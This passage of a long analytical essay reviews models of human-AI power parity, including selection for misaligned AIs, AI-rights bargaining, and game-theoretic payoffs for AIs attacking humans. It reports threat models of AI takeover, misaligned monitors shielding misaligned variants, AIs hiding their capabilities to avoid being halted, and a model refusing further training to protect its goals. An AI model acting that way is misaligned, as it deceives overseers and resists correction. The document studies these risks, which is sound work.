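If people could identify helpful AI copies with 90 percent accuracy and helping cost 10 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent would be enough, even for AIs that could recover alone. Rewards seem more reliable than waiting for disasters, but people would have to pay for them. Since 90 percent of helpful copies would be rewarded, the total would come to about 11 percent of AI's resources. If wages were proportional to work done, the rewards would use up all human wages once AIs did about nine times as much work as people, and beyond that point people would have to draw on what they own.

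### How much help people need

An AI population that is sometimes helpful may still not be helpful enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population per generation as

$$\gamma_H + \Lambda\,[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-],$$

where $\gamma_H$ is the growth rate without AI, $f$ is the fraction of AI activity that helps people, and $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the strengths of the benefit from helpful activity and the harm from the rest. $\Lambda$ is AI's influence, which rises with the number of AIs per human towards a limit $\Lambda_\infty$. Setting the growth rate to zero at that limit gives the share of helpful activity that people need:

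$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

Suppose AI can grow faster than the human population without any human help. If $f^*$ is above $f_{\text{req}}$, both populations grow without limit. If it is below, the human population eventually shrinks to nothing.

For example, let $\gamma_H = 0.1$, $\beta_+ = 0.4$, $\beta_- = 0.2$ and $\Lambda_\infty = 1$. The human population would grow by about 10 percent a generation without AI and shrink by about 10 percent beside a large AI population that never helped. The required share is then $(0.2-0.1)/0.6$, or 16.7 percent. Suppose also that the failure rate and cost of helping are the same as before, and that AIs have 2 percent of people's capacity to restore them.

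| Accuracy with which people restore helpful AIs | Share of helpful activity that selection favours | Human population in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 18.0 percent | Grows |
| 99 percent | 17.0 percent | Grows |
| 95 percent | 12.4 percent | Dies out |
| 90 percent | 5.3 percent | Dies out |
| 85 percent | 0 | Dies out |

A small loss of accuracy would put the human population into slow decline. At 95 percent accuracy, it would shrink by about 2.6 percent a generation and take roughly 700 years to halve.

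Coexistence in this model is also very far from parity. In the top row of the table, the human population grows by less than 1 percent a generation. If the number of AIs grew by half in each normal cycle, and a cycle lasted between three months and a year, AIs would outnumber people by many thousands to one within one human generation. People would survive because AIs kept finding it worthwhile to help them.

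### How the incentive to help wears away

Growth in the number of AIs can remove their incentive to help. If people can restore only a limited number of AIs, each AI can expect less help from people as the AI population grows, while its own capacity to recover stays the same. So $h$ rises in proportion to the number of AIs. In the example with perfect accuracy, helpfulness falls below the required share once the number of AIs has grown by 70 percent, and disappears once it has grown about tenfold. At the 25-fold annual growth estimated earlier, the population would reach those points in about two months and nine months.

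Lo and Zhao prove that if AI can keep growing without human help, the dilution of that help among more AIs ends helpful behaviour for good. If AI can't grow without it, failures keep reducing the AI population, and helpfulness can return. But dilution applies only to help that people have to divide among AIs, such as repairs to individual data centres. A patch to a model's weights restores every copy at once.

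An AI lineage could also spend resources on its own recovery, for example on backups or robot repair crews. Suppose each unit of resources spent on helping people returns nine units of recovery, because grateful people help the lineage recover. Selection favours helping as long as a unit spent on self-reliance returns less than nine. Once it returns more, selection favours spending everything on self-reliance, and helpfulness drops straight to zero.

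People might also stop checking which AIs have been helpful. Checking takes effort, while everyone benefits from living among helpful AIs. If everyone benefits equally, people who don't check do better than people who do. In the model, checking then dies out, followed by helpfulness and then humanity. If people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

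The model treats checking as an inherited trait, so it would take many generations to disappear, which is far too slow to matter during a parity window of months or years. Checking could disappear faster among companies, though. A company that buys the cheapest AI without checking how it behaves saves money immediately, and its competitors may have to do the same. Governments could counter this, for example by requiring everyone to check, but the model leaves out such measures.

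### One starting point, two endings

Lo and Zhao also simulate a case in which people's capacity to restore AIs depends on the size of the human population. A larger population then makes helping more worthwhile for AIs, and more help from AIs allows the population to grow. Decline can also reinforce itself, because a smaller population gives AIs less reason to help.

Two of the simulations started from identical conditions. AIs at first helped less than the required 32 percent of the time, but there were too few of them to do much harm, so the human population grew. In one run, five shared failures hit the AIs during the first human generation. The failures slowed AI's growth and gave the human population time to expand, and helpfulness passed the required share in the fourth generation. In the other run, only one failure occurred in the first generation. AI's influence rose too soon, the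 human population began to shrink, and helpfulness fell to zero. Helpfulness passed the required share within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of failures.

The outcome can depend on luck, and early disasters for AI can be good for people. The 52 percent figure means little, because it reflects how close the chosen parameters are to the boundary between the two outcomes.

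The simulations also assume that AIs switch immediately to whatever mix of behaviour grows fastest, but selection would take much longer. In three other examples, selection took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to bring an AI population close to the best mix. Delays that long might well change the outcome of a race that depends on timing.

The result changes if AIs can't recover from failures without people. In a third simulation, AIs help only 20 percent of the time, and the human population shrinks as they multiply. Fewer people can restore fewer AIs, so each failure does more damage until the AI population collapses. The human population then recovers, and the cycle starts again. Lo and Zhao prove that AIs like these can't drive the human population to zero.

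This is one of the few proposed mechanisms that would push humans and AIs back toward balance, because a large AI majority eventually undermines itself. But it takes effect only after so many people have died that too few are left to keep the AIs running, and it requires that the AIs never learn to repair themselves.

### Stability under governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, which Somyajit Chakraborty wrote in April 2026, is more hopeful. It proves that humans and AIs can reach a single stable state of coexistence from any starting point, as long as governance is strong enough. The full model gives each person and AI separate scores for physical security, trust and social legitimacy. A simplified version with one score for each side shows where the stability comes from:

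$$\frac{dH}{dt} = b - qH + mA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = b - (q+g)A + mH - \nu A^3.$$

$H$ and $A$ now measure how well humans and AIs are doing, instead of how many there are. Each side receives some outside support $b$, limits itself with strength $q$ and benefits from the other with strength $m$. Governance holds AI back with strength $g$, and the last term slows AI more and more sharply as it develops. Every starting point leads to the same stable state if

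$$q(q+g) > m^2.$$

Stability therefore depends on self-limits and governance outweighing the benefits each side gives the other. Without limits, each side's gains would feed the other's and both would keep growing. If $q = 1$ and $m = 2$, governance has to be stronger than 3. If AI and people become more useful to each other and $m$ doubles to 4, governance has to be stronger than 15. The proof holds all these strengths constant, so it doesn't show that governance could keep up with rapidly improving AI.

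The result also depends heavily on two other assumptions. First, the term $-\nu A^3$ guarantees that AI's development levels off, which is the point in dispute. Second, the equations give each side the same effect on the other, and in the full model all the scores change in ways that increase one shared measure of coexistence. This rules out an AI that benefits from people while making them worse off. The proof would no longer apply if AI's carrying capacity kept growing or if AI gained at people's expense.

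Chakraborty's simulations are less reassuring than the proof. With moderate governance, the coexistence score for humans and AIs was 0.991 out of 1. Without governance, the score fell to 0.320 and AI came to dominate. Very strict governance prevented domination but held back useful development so much that the score was only 0.352.

Another set of simulations started from 1,225 combinations of AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7 percent to a state in which neither side benefited much. The initial level of AI development mattered most, with high levels usually leading to domination. These simulations must fall outside the conditions of the proof, because under those conditions every starting point would lead to the same result. If anything, they support the argument for establishing governance before AI reaches parity.

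### What the percentages mean

The similarity between Chakraborty's 52.5 percent and Lo and Zhao's 52 percent is a coincidence. One is a percentage of starting points on a grid, and the other is a percentage of random sequences of failures from a single starting point. Neither is a probability that humanity will survive, because nobody has fitted either model to data.

Lo and Zhao show that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of parameters. They drew 400,000 combinations from ranges that seemed reasonable and found that selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in only 2.4 percent. These runs assumed that AIs couldn't recover without people, the most favourable case for helpfulness. Adding a 20 percent reward for helpful behaviour raised the figure to 36.4 percent. Using more favourable ranges for four of the parameters, with no reward, raised it to 99.7 percent. Better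 data could narrow these ranges, but no AI failures of the kind the model describes are on record, so even the failure rate is a guess.

The models are more useful for testing arguments. Lo and Zhao's model is a clear counterexample to the argument that AIs will treat humans well if they need humans. It also identifies quantities worth measuring now, such as how much of the work of restoring failed AI systems still requires people, and how often customers can tell a helpful AI from one that isn't.

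### Natural selection or domestication

All of this assumes that AIs evolve by something like natural selection. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they will, because AIs vary, new ones resemble the ones developers copy them from, and some spread more than others. Competition between companies and between armies would then favour selfish AIs. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law, for example, has more options than one told not to break it, and will sometimes make more money. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less scrupulous developers could build AIs that displace them.

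Mohseni turns this argument into a condition. Suppose that the more resources an AI variant holds on to, the faster it multiplies. Aligned variants give people a share $x_a$ of their resources, and misaligned ones give nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. The misaligned variant spreads if

$$\sigma q < x_a.$$

If aligned AIs leave people 10 percent of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, the penalty for those caught has to be at least 20 percent of their resources. The required penalty rises with the share that aligned AIs leave to people.

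The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors won't report misaligned variants. If monitors initially catch a fraction $q_0$ of misaligned variants, those variants take over once their share of the population exceeds $1 - x_a/(\sigma q_0)$. When the penalty $\sigma$ is half of a variant's resources, this tipping point is 75 percent if monitors initially catch 80 percent of misaligned variants, but 20 percent if they catch only 25 percent.

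The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and have often chosen docile ones. Developers likewise choose which AIs to copy, and customers mostly want obedient ones. Developers also borrow ideas from one another's systems and redesign their own from scratch, whereas natural selection works best on small changes passed down separate lines of descent.

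This is a strong reply as long as people control which AIs get copied. A developer that retires a misaligned model takes away all its resources, so $\sigma$ is 1. In the example with a 10 percent share for humans, monitors would then need to catch only one misaligned variant in ten. But breeders select for what they want, which isn't always good for everyone else. A company, for example, may want an AI that bends the rules profitably. Strong penalties can also favour AIs that evade evaluation over AIs that are aligned. And if AIs take over the design of new AIs, the breeders may no longer be human.

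Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would be very dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or digital. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he finds selection a more convincing reason for concern than the better-known argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. So Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks mainly about whether people will keep control of AI reproduction.

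Good behaviour that people have bred into AIs may not last if people lose control. Lo and Zhao consider AIs that people once forced to be helpful but no longer reward for it. If helping uses up 5 percent of their resources in each cycle, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to selfish ones falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation.

Under Mohseni's assumptions, with aligned AIs giving up 10 percent of their resources and no penalties, misaligned variants would take about 44 cycles to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. That is 11 to 44 years if each cycle lasts between three months and a year. At that pace, selection would be too slow to end parity, and extra copies or better software could end it much sooner. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become far shorter, perhaps only minutes, once AIs can modify and copy their own code.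 Selection could then transform an AI population within days, but only after people had stopped deciding which AIs to copy.

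## Legal rights and trade between humans and AIs of similar power

Natural selection might take decades to turn AIs against people, but an AI that expected people to shut it down would have a reason to act against them much sooner. The most developed plan for avoiding such a conflict is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Peter Salib, the law professor who argues that AIs may not want to improve themselves, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. The plan is meant to protect humans, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

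The plan is for AIs that have their own goals, can anticipate what others will do, and have moderate power. Salib and Goldstein call an AI low-power if humans can reliably control it and high-power if it could reliably overpower humanity. Between these are AIs of roughly human ability, "with large error bars in both directions", which might win or lose a conflict with humans. The plan therefore applies when humans and AIs have roughly equal power.

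### Why both sides would attack under current law

An AI is now the property of the company that made it. If the AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent, and the police and courts would support the company's right to do so. The replaced AI would then achieve none of its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it expects people to fight back, it has a reason to strike hard enough that they can't. People who foresee this have a reason to strike first.

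Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with a table of payoffs, in which the AI's payoff comes first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same choice. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the numbers, not their exact size. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

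The dilemma depends on the assumption that a successful attack pays better than peace. Suppose an AI that defeated humanity would keep only a fraction $\theta$ of the 5,000, because it would lose the people who maintain its chips and power supply. Attacking peaceful humans would then be worse for the AI than peace if

$$5{,}000\,\theta < 3{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad \theta < 0.6.$$

Dependence could keep the peace for a while, but only if it were mutual. If humans also depended on the AI enough to get less than 3,000 from attacking it, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, even without new rights. But once the AI's independence passed 0.6, it would do better by attacking, no matter what humans did, and humans who knew this would attack too.

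### Why a right not to be shut down isn't enough

Governments could forbid companies from deleting or retraining an AI but still let them force it to work. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to exploit such an AI, for example by giving nearly all their computers to a more obedient successor. The payoffs would then change as follows.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
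| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI now gets more by obeying (1,500) than by rebelling (1,000). Humans get more by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change what it does. But this peace depends on the exploitation, because the AI would do better to attack humans if they left it alone.

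The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. Let $T$ be the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent, and $x$ the part of it that the new right transfers to the AI. The AI obeys only if $x$ is more than 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it only if $T - x$ is more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if $T$ is more than 4,000. If $T$ were 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no value of $x$ would bring peace.

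Even with favourable numbers, the AI might not believe a human promise of legal rights. Humans could otherwise take what those rights give the AI, so they would gain by withdrawing them later. If the AI were also growing stronger, humans would have a reason to break the promise while they still could.

### How trade changes the game

Contracts solve a smaller version of the same problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest exchange, but one who cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If neither trusts the other, they don't trade, and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves both with 2, which is less than they would get from an honest exchange.

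Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to go to war, because the winner could destroy the courts that would enforce it. But they could make ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing time. They could repeat these exchanges many times, whereas a decisive war happens only once. If each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and attacking could win a side 5,000, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than it could have won by attacking.

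| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI keeps trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The right to make contracts would be of little use to an AI that couldn't also hold property and sue people for deliberately harming it. Otherwise, its owner could take everything it earned, and other people could extort money from it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Corporations already have all three rights, so there is legal precedent for giving them to something that isn't human.

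In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Daniel Filan suggests that reputation could serve many of the purposes of contracts. People rarely go to court over small purchases, and a company that cheats its customers soon becomes known for it. Salib agrees that reputation helps, but thinks it works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Reputation also can't stop an owner from legally emptying an AI's account.

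Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by attacking if the other attacks. Peace then depends on trust. Let $V$ be the total that each side expects from trade, and $p$ the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is the better choice if

$$(1-p)V > 1{,}000\,p + 5{,}000\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{V-5{,}000}{V-4{,}000}.$$

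If trade is worth 5,100, a 10 percent chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, each side should keep trading unless it thinks that chance is above 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than war, and they think granting AIs rights would also make an attack by humans seem less likely.

The model makes peace look easier than it would be. It assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 however much it has already earned from trade. If the attacker kept its earnings, only the value of future trade would give it a reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that peace takes more rounds to become the better choice. But suppose trade has a chance $q$ of ending after each round. The expected total from trade is then $3/q$, which exceeds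 5,000 only if $q$ is below 0.06 percent. Salib describes each round as a day, so trade would have to last more than four and a half years on average.

The payoffs are only illustrative, so that figure isn't a forecast. But if the number of AIs grew 25-fold a year, it would go from half the number of humans to twice that number in about five months. At that pace, trade could keep the peace only if both sides expected it to stay valuable long after parity had ended.

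Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less likely to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. None of these groups could multiply its numbers 25-fold in a year, so the evidence that trade promotes peace is stronger for rough equals than for cases where one side has pulled far ahead.

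### What each side could expect from a war

Salib and Goldstein also describe a war over a fixed stock of resources. The war would destroy 20 percent of the stock, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting would therefore give each side an expected 40 percent of the original resources. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over.

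If AI wins with probability $p$ and war destroys a fraction $d$ of the resources, AI expects $p(1-d)$ of the original resources from war and humans expect $(1-p)(1-d)$. These add up to $1-d$, so by avoiding war the two sides have $d$ left to bargain over, whoever is stronger.

| AI's chance of winning | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | What humans could get from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
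| 50 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent | 40 to 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 72 percent | 8 percent | 8 to 28 percent |
| 99 percent | 79 percent | 1 percent | 1 to 21 percent |

Peace can survive the end of power parity, but on much worse terms for humans. At even odds, both sides would prefer an equal split to war. When AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, it expects to get 72 percent of the total from war, so it wouldn't accept half.

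Peace is more fragile when war would destroy little. If AI could win while destroying only 2 percent of the resources, peace would save only that 2 percent for the two sides to bargain over, and a small misjudgement could lead to war. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could make war more damaging to AI by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. This would hurt AI more than people, since most everyday computing uses other hardware. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack less attractive.

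War can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and humans put AI's chance of winning at 50 percent while AI puts it at 90 percent. Humans would then demand at least 40 percent of the original resources and AI at least 72 percent, for a total of 112 percent. With that level of destruction, both sides could accept a deal only if AI's estimate of its own chances were no more than 25 percentage points above the humans' estimate. Filan suggests that thorough tests of AI capabilities could bring the estimates closer together, and Salib agrees. Better information wouldn't help if both sides wanted something they couldn't divide, such as global dominance.

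### Rights that AIs wouldn't get

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some rights that people have, because those rights could quickly upset the balance of power. A right to self-improvement could let AIs become much more powerful than people, and if people expected this, they would have less reason to honour the AIs' other rights. A right to reproduce could soon let AIs outnumber people by orders of magnitude. Comprehensive privacy would let AIs develop dangerous abilities in secret and make it harder to judge who would win a war. Salib and Goldstein reach no firm conclusion on political rights such as voting, though they point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in the United States without a vote.

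The rights AIs got would come with duties. The law might forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight, to get better at certain tasks where people still had an advantage, or to buy weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Because a violation might not have harmed anyone yet, the penalty would depend on how much it had helped the AI become uncontrollable.

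Such duties are enforceable only if an AI has something to lose. Salib gave Filan the example of Jeff Bezos, who has to obey many laws he probably finds annoying. Bezos could try to steal the money in Amazon's accounts and flee to Russia, but access to the company's markets is worth far more to him. An AI with property could be fined a little for minor offences, while people kept shutdown for the most serious ones.

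Parity would last only as long as someone enforced these restrictions. Even if an AI obeyed every rule, the restrictions wouldn't stop developers from training more capable systems or running many more copies of existing ones. Salib suggests that the first AI to receive rights might promise not to improve itself rapidly, and in return might want people to stop building ever more capable competitors. People could keep their side of the bargain only by limiting AI development in general, which would bring all the difficulties of enforcing compute caps and bans.

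Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan can't restrain a high-power AI, which could defeat people while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trading with them. They argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, since it would need to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted. It would also need to have so much computing power and energy that it had no use for human work, even where people had a comparative advantage. This is a good reason to think that peace could outlast equal ability. But the terms could become very poor for people long before AI reached that point, as the war example shows.

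### Whether rights would make AI more dangerous

An AI that can earn money can use it to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think this would make matters worse only if the AI started with moderate power, could use its rights to gain much more, and ended up so powerful that it no longer needed peace. Rights would then postpone a war that humans might have won until they were certain to lose it. In their model, though, war is almost certain without rights, so granting rights can't make it more likely.

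That reply works only if humans and AIs really are in the prisoner's dilemma it assumes. If companies could control an AI reliably, or if it depended on people too much to gain from attacking them, there would be no war for rights to prevent, and the wealth it gained through those rights might create a danger. Salib and Goldstein say that truly low-power AIs would stay controllable even with rights. If an AI needed only money to become a threat, they wouldn't count it as low-power. But this is partly a matter of definition, and it doesn't help a government decide which kind of AI it is dealing with.

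Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. The latest safe date is when the first AI reaches moderate power, but people may not recognise that moment. If people granted rights to weaker AIs, they would give up work they could otherwise force those AIs to do for nothing. Doing so before AIs were able to attack would help to show that people meant to cooperate. AIs would still have to be capable enough to benefit from their rights. In most American states, children can cancel contracts because they might agree to foolish bargains, as AIs sometimes do.

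Acting early would also leave time for legislation, which is slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to come into force, longer than most estimates of how long AI would stay within a factor of two of human capability. A government that waited for proof that AI had reached moderate power would probably act too late.

### Whether humans or AIs would strike first

The most serious objection is that both sides might expect parity to end and fight before it does. Filan argues that AI is easier to improve than people are, so everyone may expect AIs to become powerful enough to take whatever humans have. Humans would then have a reason to attack while they still could, and AIs would have a reason to attack first.

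Salib accepts this reasoning if both sides can predict a date in the near future when trade will stop being worthwhile, and tells Filan to be "medium worried". An end to trade two million years from now would not change anyone's plans. Salib also notes that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead, because trade is cheaper than war and can continue indefinitely. The example supports the idea that very unequal powers can trade, but it gives less reason for optimism about the terms, since the CIA organised a coup in Guatemala in 1954 after the government there had taken land from an American fruit company.

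In the war example, humans who fight at even odds can expect 40 percent of today's resources. If they wait until AI's chance of winning is 90 percent, they might get only 8 percent of the resources that exist by then. Leaving aside what they earn in the meantime, they do better by waiting only if total resources grow more than fivefold. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI makes the world richer faster than humans lose bargaining power, which would make an early war less tempting. Trade with AIs might create that much wealth, but AI could also gain power in months while new factories and power stations took years to build.

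Filan doubts that trade would last, even if AIs could gain from it in principle. AIs might offer wages too low to live on, or find that explaining a job to a person took more effort than doing it. Even sweeping around a server could be hard to explain if some parts were safe to touch only with a certain kind of broom. Salib agrees that either problem could end trade. The plan requires only that both sides believe trade might continue indefinitely, so Filan joked that researchers should study whether it will but not tell the AIs the answer. Peace would be precarious if it depended on neither side being able to predict that trade would end.

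Humans and AIs could use the early years of trade to make a later balance of power more likely. Salib suggests that an AI's rights could depend on whether it obeys rules that slow AI progress without stopping it. The AI might accept these rules if it preferred a secure income to a gamble on winning everything. But it would have less reason to accept them, or to keep obeying them, if it expected to become far stronger by waiting.

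### Who would build an AI that could leave

Companies would earn little from AIs that were free to work for someone else. Filan suspects that the plan would amount to a pause in AI development, and Salib agrees that companies might stop building such AIs or move to another country. An AI could instead pay its developer a share of its income, perhaps 15 or 20 percent, until investors had made 100 times their investment. This would preserve most of the incentive to build AIs, so it would do less to prolong parity.

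Filan also pointed out that rights might halt an AI's training partway through. A model capable enough to qualify for rights might refuse further training because it could change the model's goals. The model would then stay close to the level at which rights began, which is one of the few ways the plan itself could keep AI near human ability. Salib hadn't considered this. Filan also suggested a way around it, which is to let an AI refuse changes to itself but give it no right to stop its developer from copying it and training the copy.

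Rights could also conflict with safety measures. Many developers want to monitor AIs closely and retrain any that fail a test. Salib thinks that monitoring an AI to make it do only what its owner wanted would count as an attack in the model, as would a test that led to shutdown or retraining. People could still monitor AIs to detect crimes, or offer better terms to those that agreed to closer supervision. This approach would mean giving up some control over an AI in the hope that it would have less reason to escape, which would not be worthwhile if people could already control it reliably.

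The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio thinks giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake, because people would no longer be allowed to shut them down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes this view from a newspaper interview and replies that human rights law routinely balances different groups' rights against each other. Under Salib and Goldstein's plan, people could still shut down an AI that had committed a serious enough offence. But a dangerous AI could do its damage within hours, and a court might take months to decide its case.

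Salib and Goldstein expect that if AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would unite against them, and they doubt that legal rights would prevent this. That is reassuring about emergencies, but it weakens the case for giving AIs rights. Rights are supposed to convince AIs that people won't destroy them, and an AI would have less reason to rely on its rights if it expected people to set them aside when frightened enough.

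## Whether agreements made at parity can outlast it

AIs might doubt that frightened humans would honour AI rights, and humans would have as much reason to doubt AIs' promises. If parity lasts only months or years, for most of any long agreement AIs would be strong enough to ignore terms they had accepted as equals.

### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why two states sometimes fight when both would prefer a deal. One cause is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later and no higher authority will stop it. The other state may then attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

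This can happen even if both sides agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly. It can also happen when the declining state doesn't expect an attack, because the peace it would have to accept later may be bad enough. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

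The same problem could arise between humans and AIs. In an 11-year version of the earlier war example, the resources are worth 100 a year. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning a war during the first year, while parity lasts, and AI has a 90 percent chance during the next ten. War again destroys 20 percent of the resources, this time permanently.

If humans fight during parity, they can expect 40 a year for 11 years, a total of 440. If they wait, a later war would give them only 8 a year, so AIs wouldn't have to offer them more than that after parity ends. Even if AIs handed over everything during the year of parity, humans would end up with 180 over the same 11 years.

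| Outcome over 11 years | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| War during parity | 440 | 440 |
| AIs give up everything during parity, then 8 a year | 180 | 920 |
| Equal split throughout | 550 | 550 |

Both sides would prefer the equal split to war. But humans fight because they know that after the first year AIs could demand 92 a year instead of 50.

A shorter period of parity makes the problem worse, because AIs have less time to compensate humans in advance. With these numbers, payments during parity can keep the peace only if the period humans care about afterwards is less than 1.9 times as long as parity. If parity lasted five months, the payments would work only if humans cared about no more than the next nine months.

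Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of bargaining failure. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning increases by $\Delta$ between one round of bargaining and the next, and war destroys a fraction $d$ of the resources. If both sides care enough about the future, they fight when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

A shift causes war when the declining side would lose more by waiting than both sides together would save by avoiding war. If war would destroy 20 percent of everything, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Making war more destructive can therefore partly substitute for a credible promise, but the damage would be terrible if war happened anyway.

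Salib and Goldstein's plan for AI rights relies on repeated trade, which may not solve the problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the betrayal might kill him. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result for humans and AI. If the AI has enough to gain from seizing control, conflict is the only equilibrium, and expecting humans to attack gives it more reason to fight.

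Judging from history, a commitment problem makes war more likely but not inevitable. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made Germany much more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that it would have caused the war on its own. Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully, although that shift took decades.

Uncertainty may also help make promises credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Such a promise would be hard to make if the adversaries were sure that the United States would gain this advantage and use it, and easier if they had doubts. Humans are similarly unsure what AIs will want, but much more confident that AIs will pull ahead if development continues.

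### When humans would halt AI development

Humans could also act early without starting a war, by halting AI development. In Mohseni's two-period model, a halt preserves the current agreement. If humans continue development, they must later bargain with a more capable and independent AI. They halt whenever they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off than the current one, even if a different agreement would benefit both sides.

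In one example, AI becomes 50 times as capable between the two periods, and humans learn to do more with their resources. If the AI's alignment is 0.8, humans get all the resources in the first period. They would be just as well off later with 30 percent, and the AI could use the other 70 percent for its own goal. But the AI can't commit to leaving humans their 30 percent, so humans usually halt.

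Mohseni tried 1,681 combinations of independence and bargaining power for the later AI. The table shows how often humans halted a transition that could have benefited both sides.

| AI's alignment | Combinations in which humans halt and both sides lose out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 percent |
| 0.8 | 86 percent |
| 0.99 | 43 percent |
| 0.998 or more | None |

These percentages depend on the chosen parameters and aren't probabilities. Surprisingly, a moderately aligned AI leads to more halts than one that doesn't care about people. It treats people better at first, so they have more to lose by letting it become stronger.

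Without a binding promise from AIs, halting is still the best choice for humans in these cases. If AIs could make such a promise, humans would halt only when no later agreement could benefit both sides.

To halt in time, humans also have to know how capable AI has become. A rule that stops development once AI reaches a certain level gives AIs a reason to hide their abilities. Suppose continuing is worth $V$ to an AI and tests detect concealment with probability $\eta$. Hiding is then worthwhile if it costs the AI less than

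$$(1-\eta)V.$$

If tests catch half of all concealment, an AI should be willing to give up almost half of what it would gain from continuing in order to hide its abilities. An aligned AI that wants to go on operating also has this reason to hide them, so in Mohseni's model concealment isn't evidence of misalignment. Mohseni shows that under these conditions all highly capable AIs hide their abilities, as long as such AIs aren't too common. Parity might therefore end before humans knew it had begun. Mohseni recommends not basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

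### Whether justice itself needs rough equals

AIs might keep their promises because they think breaking them would be unjust. But according to an influential view in philosophy, justice applies only among rough equals.

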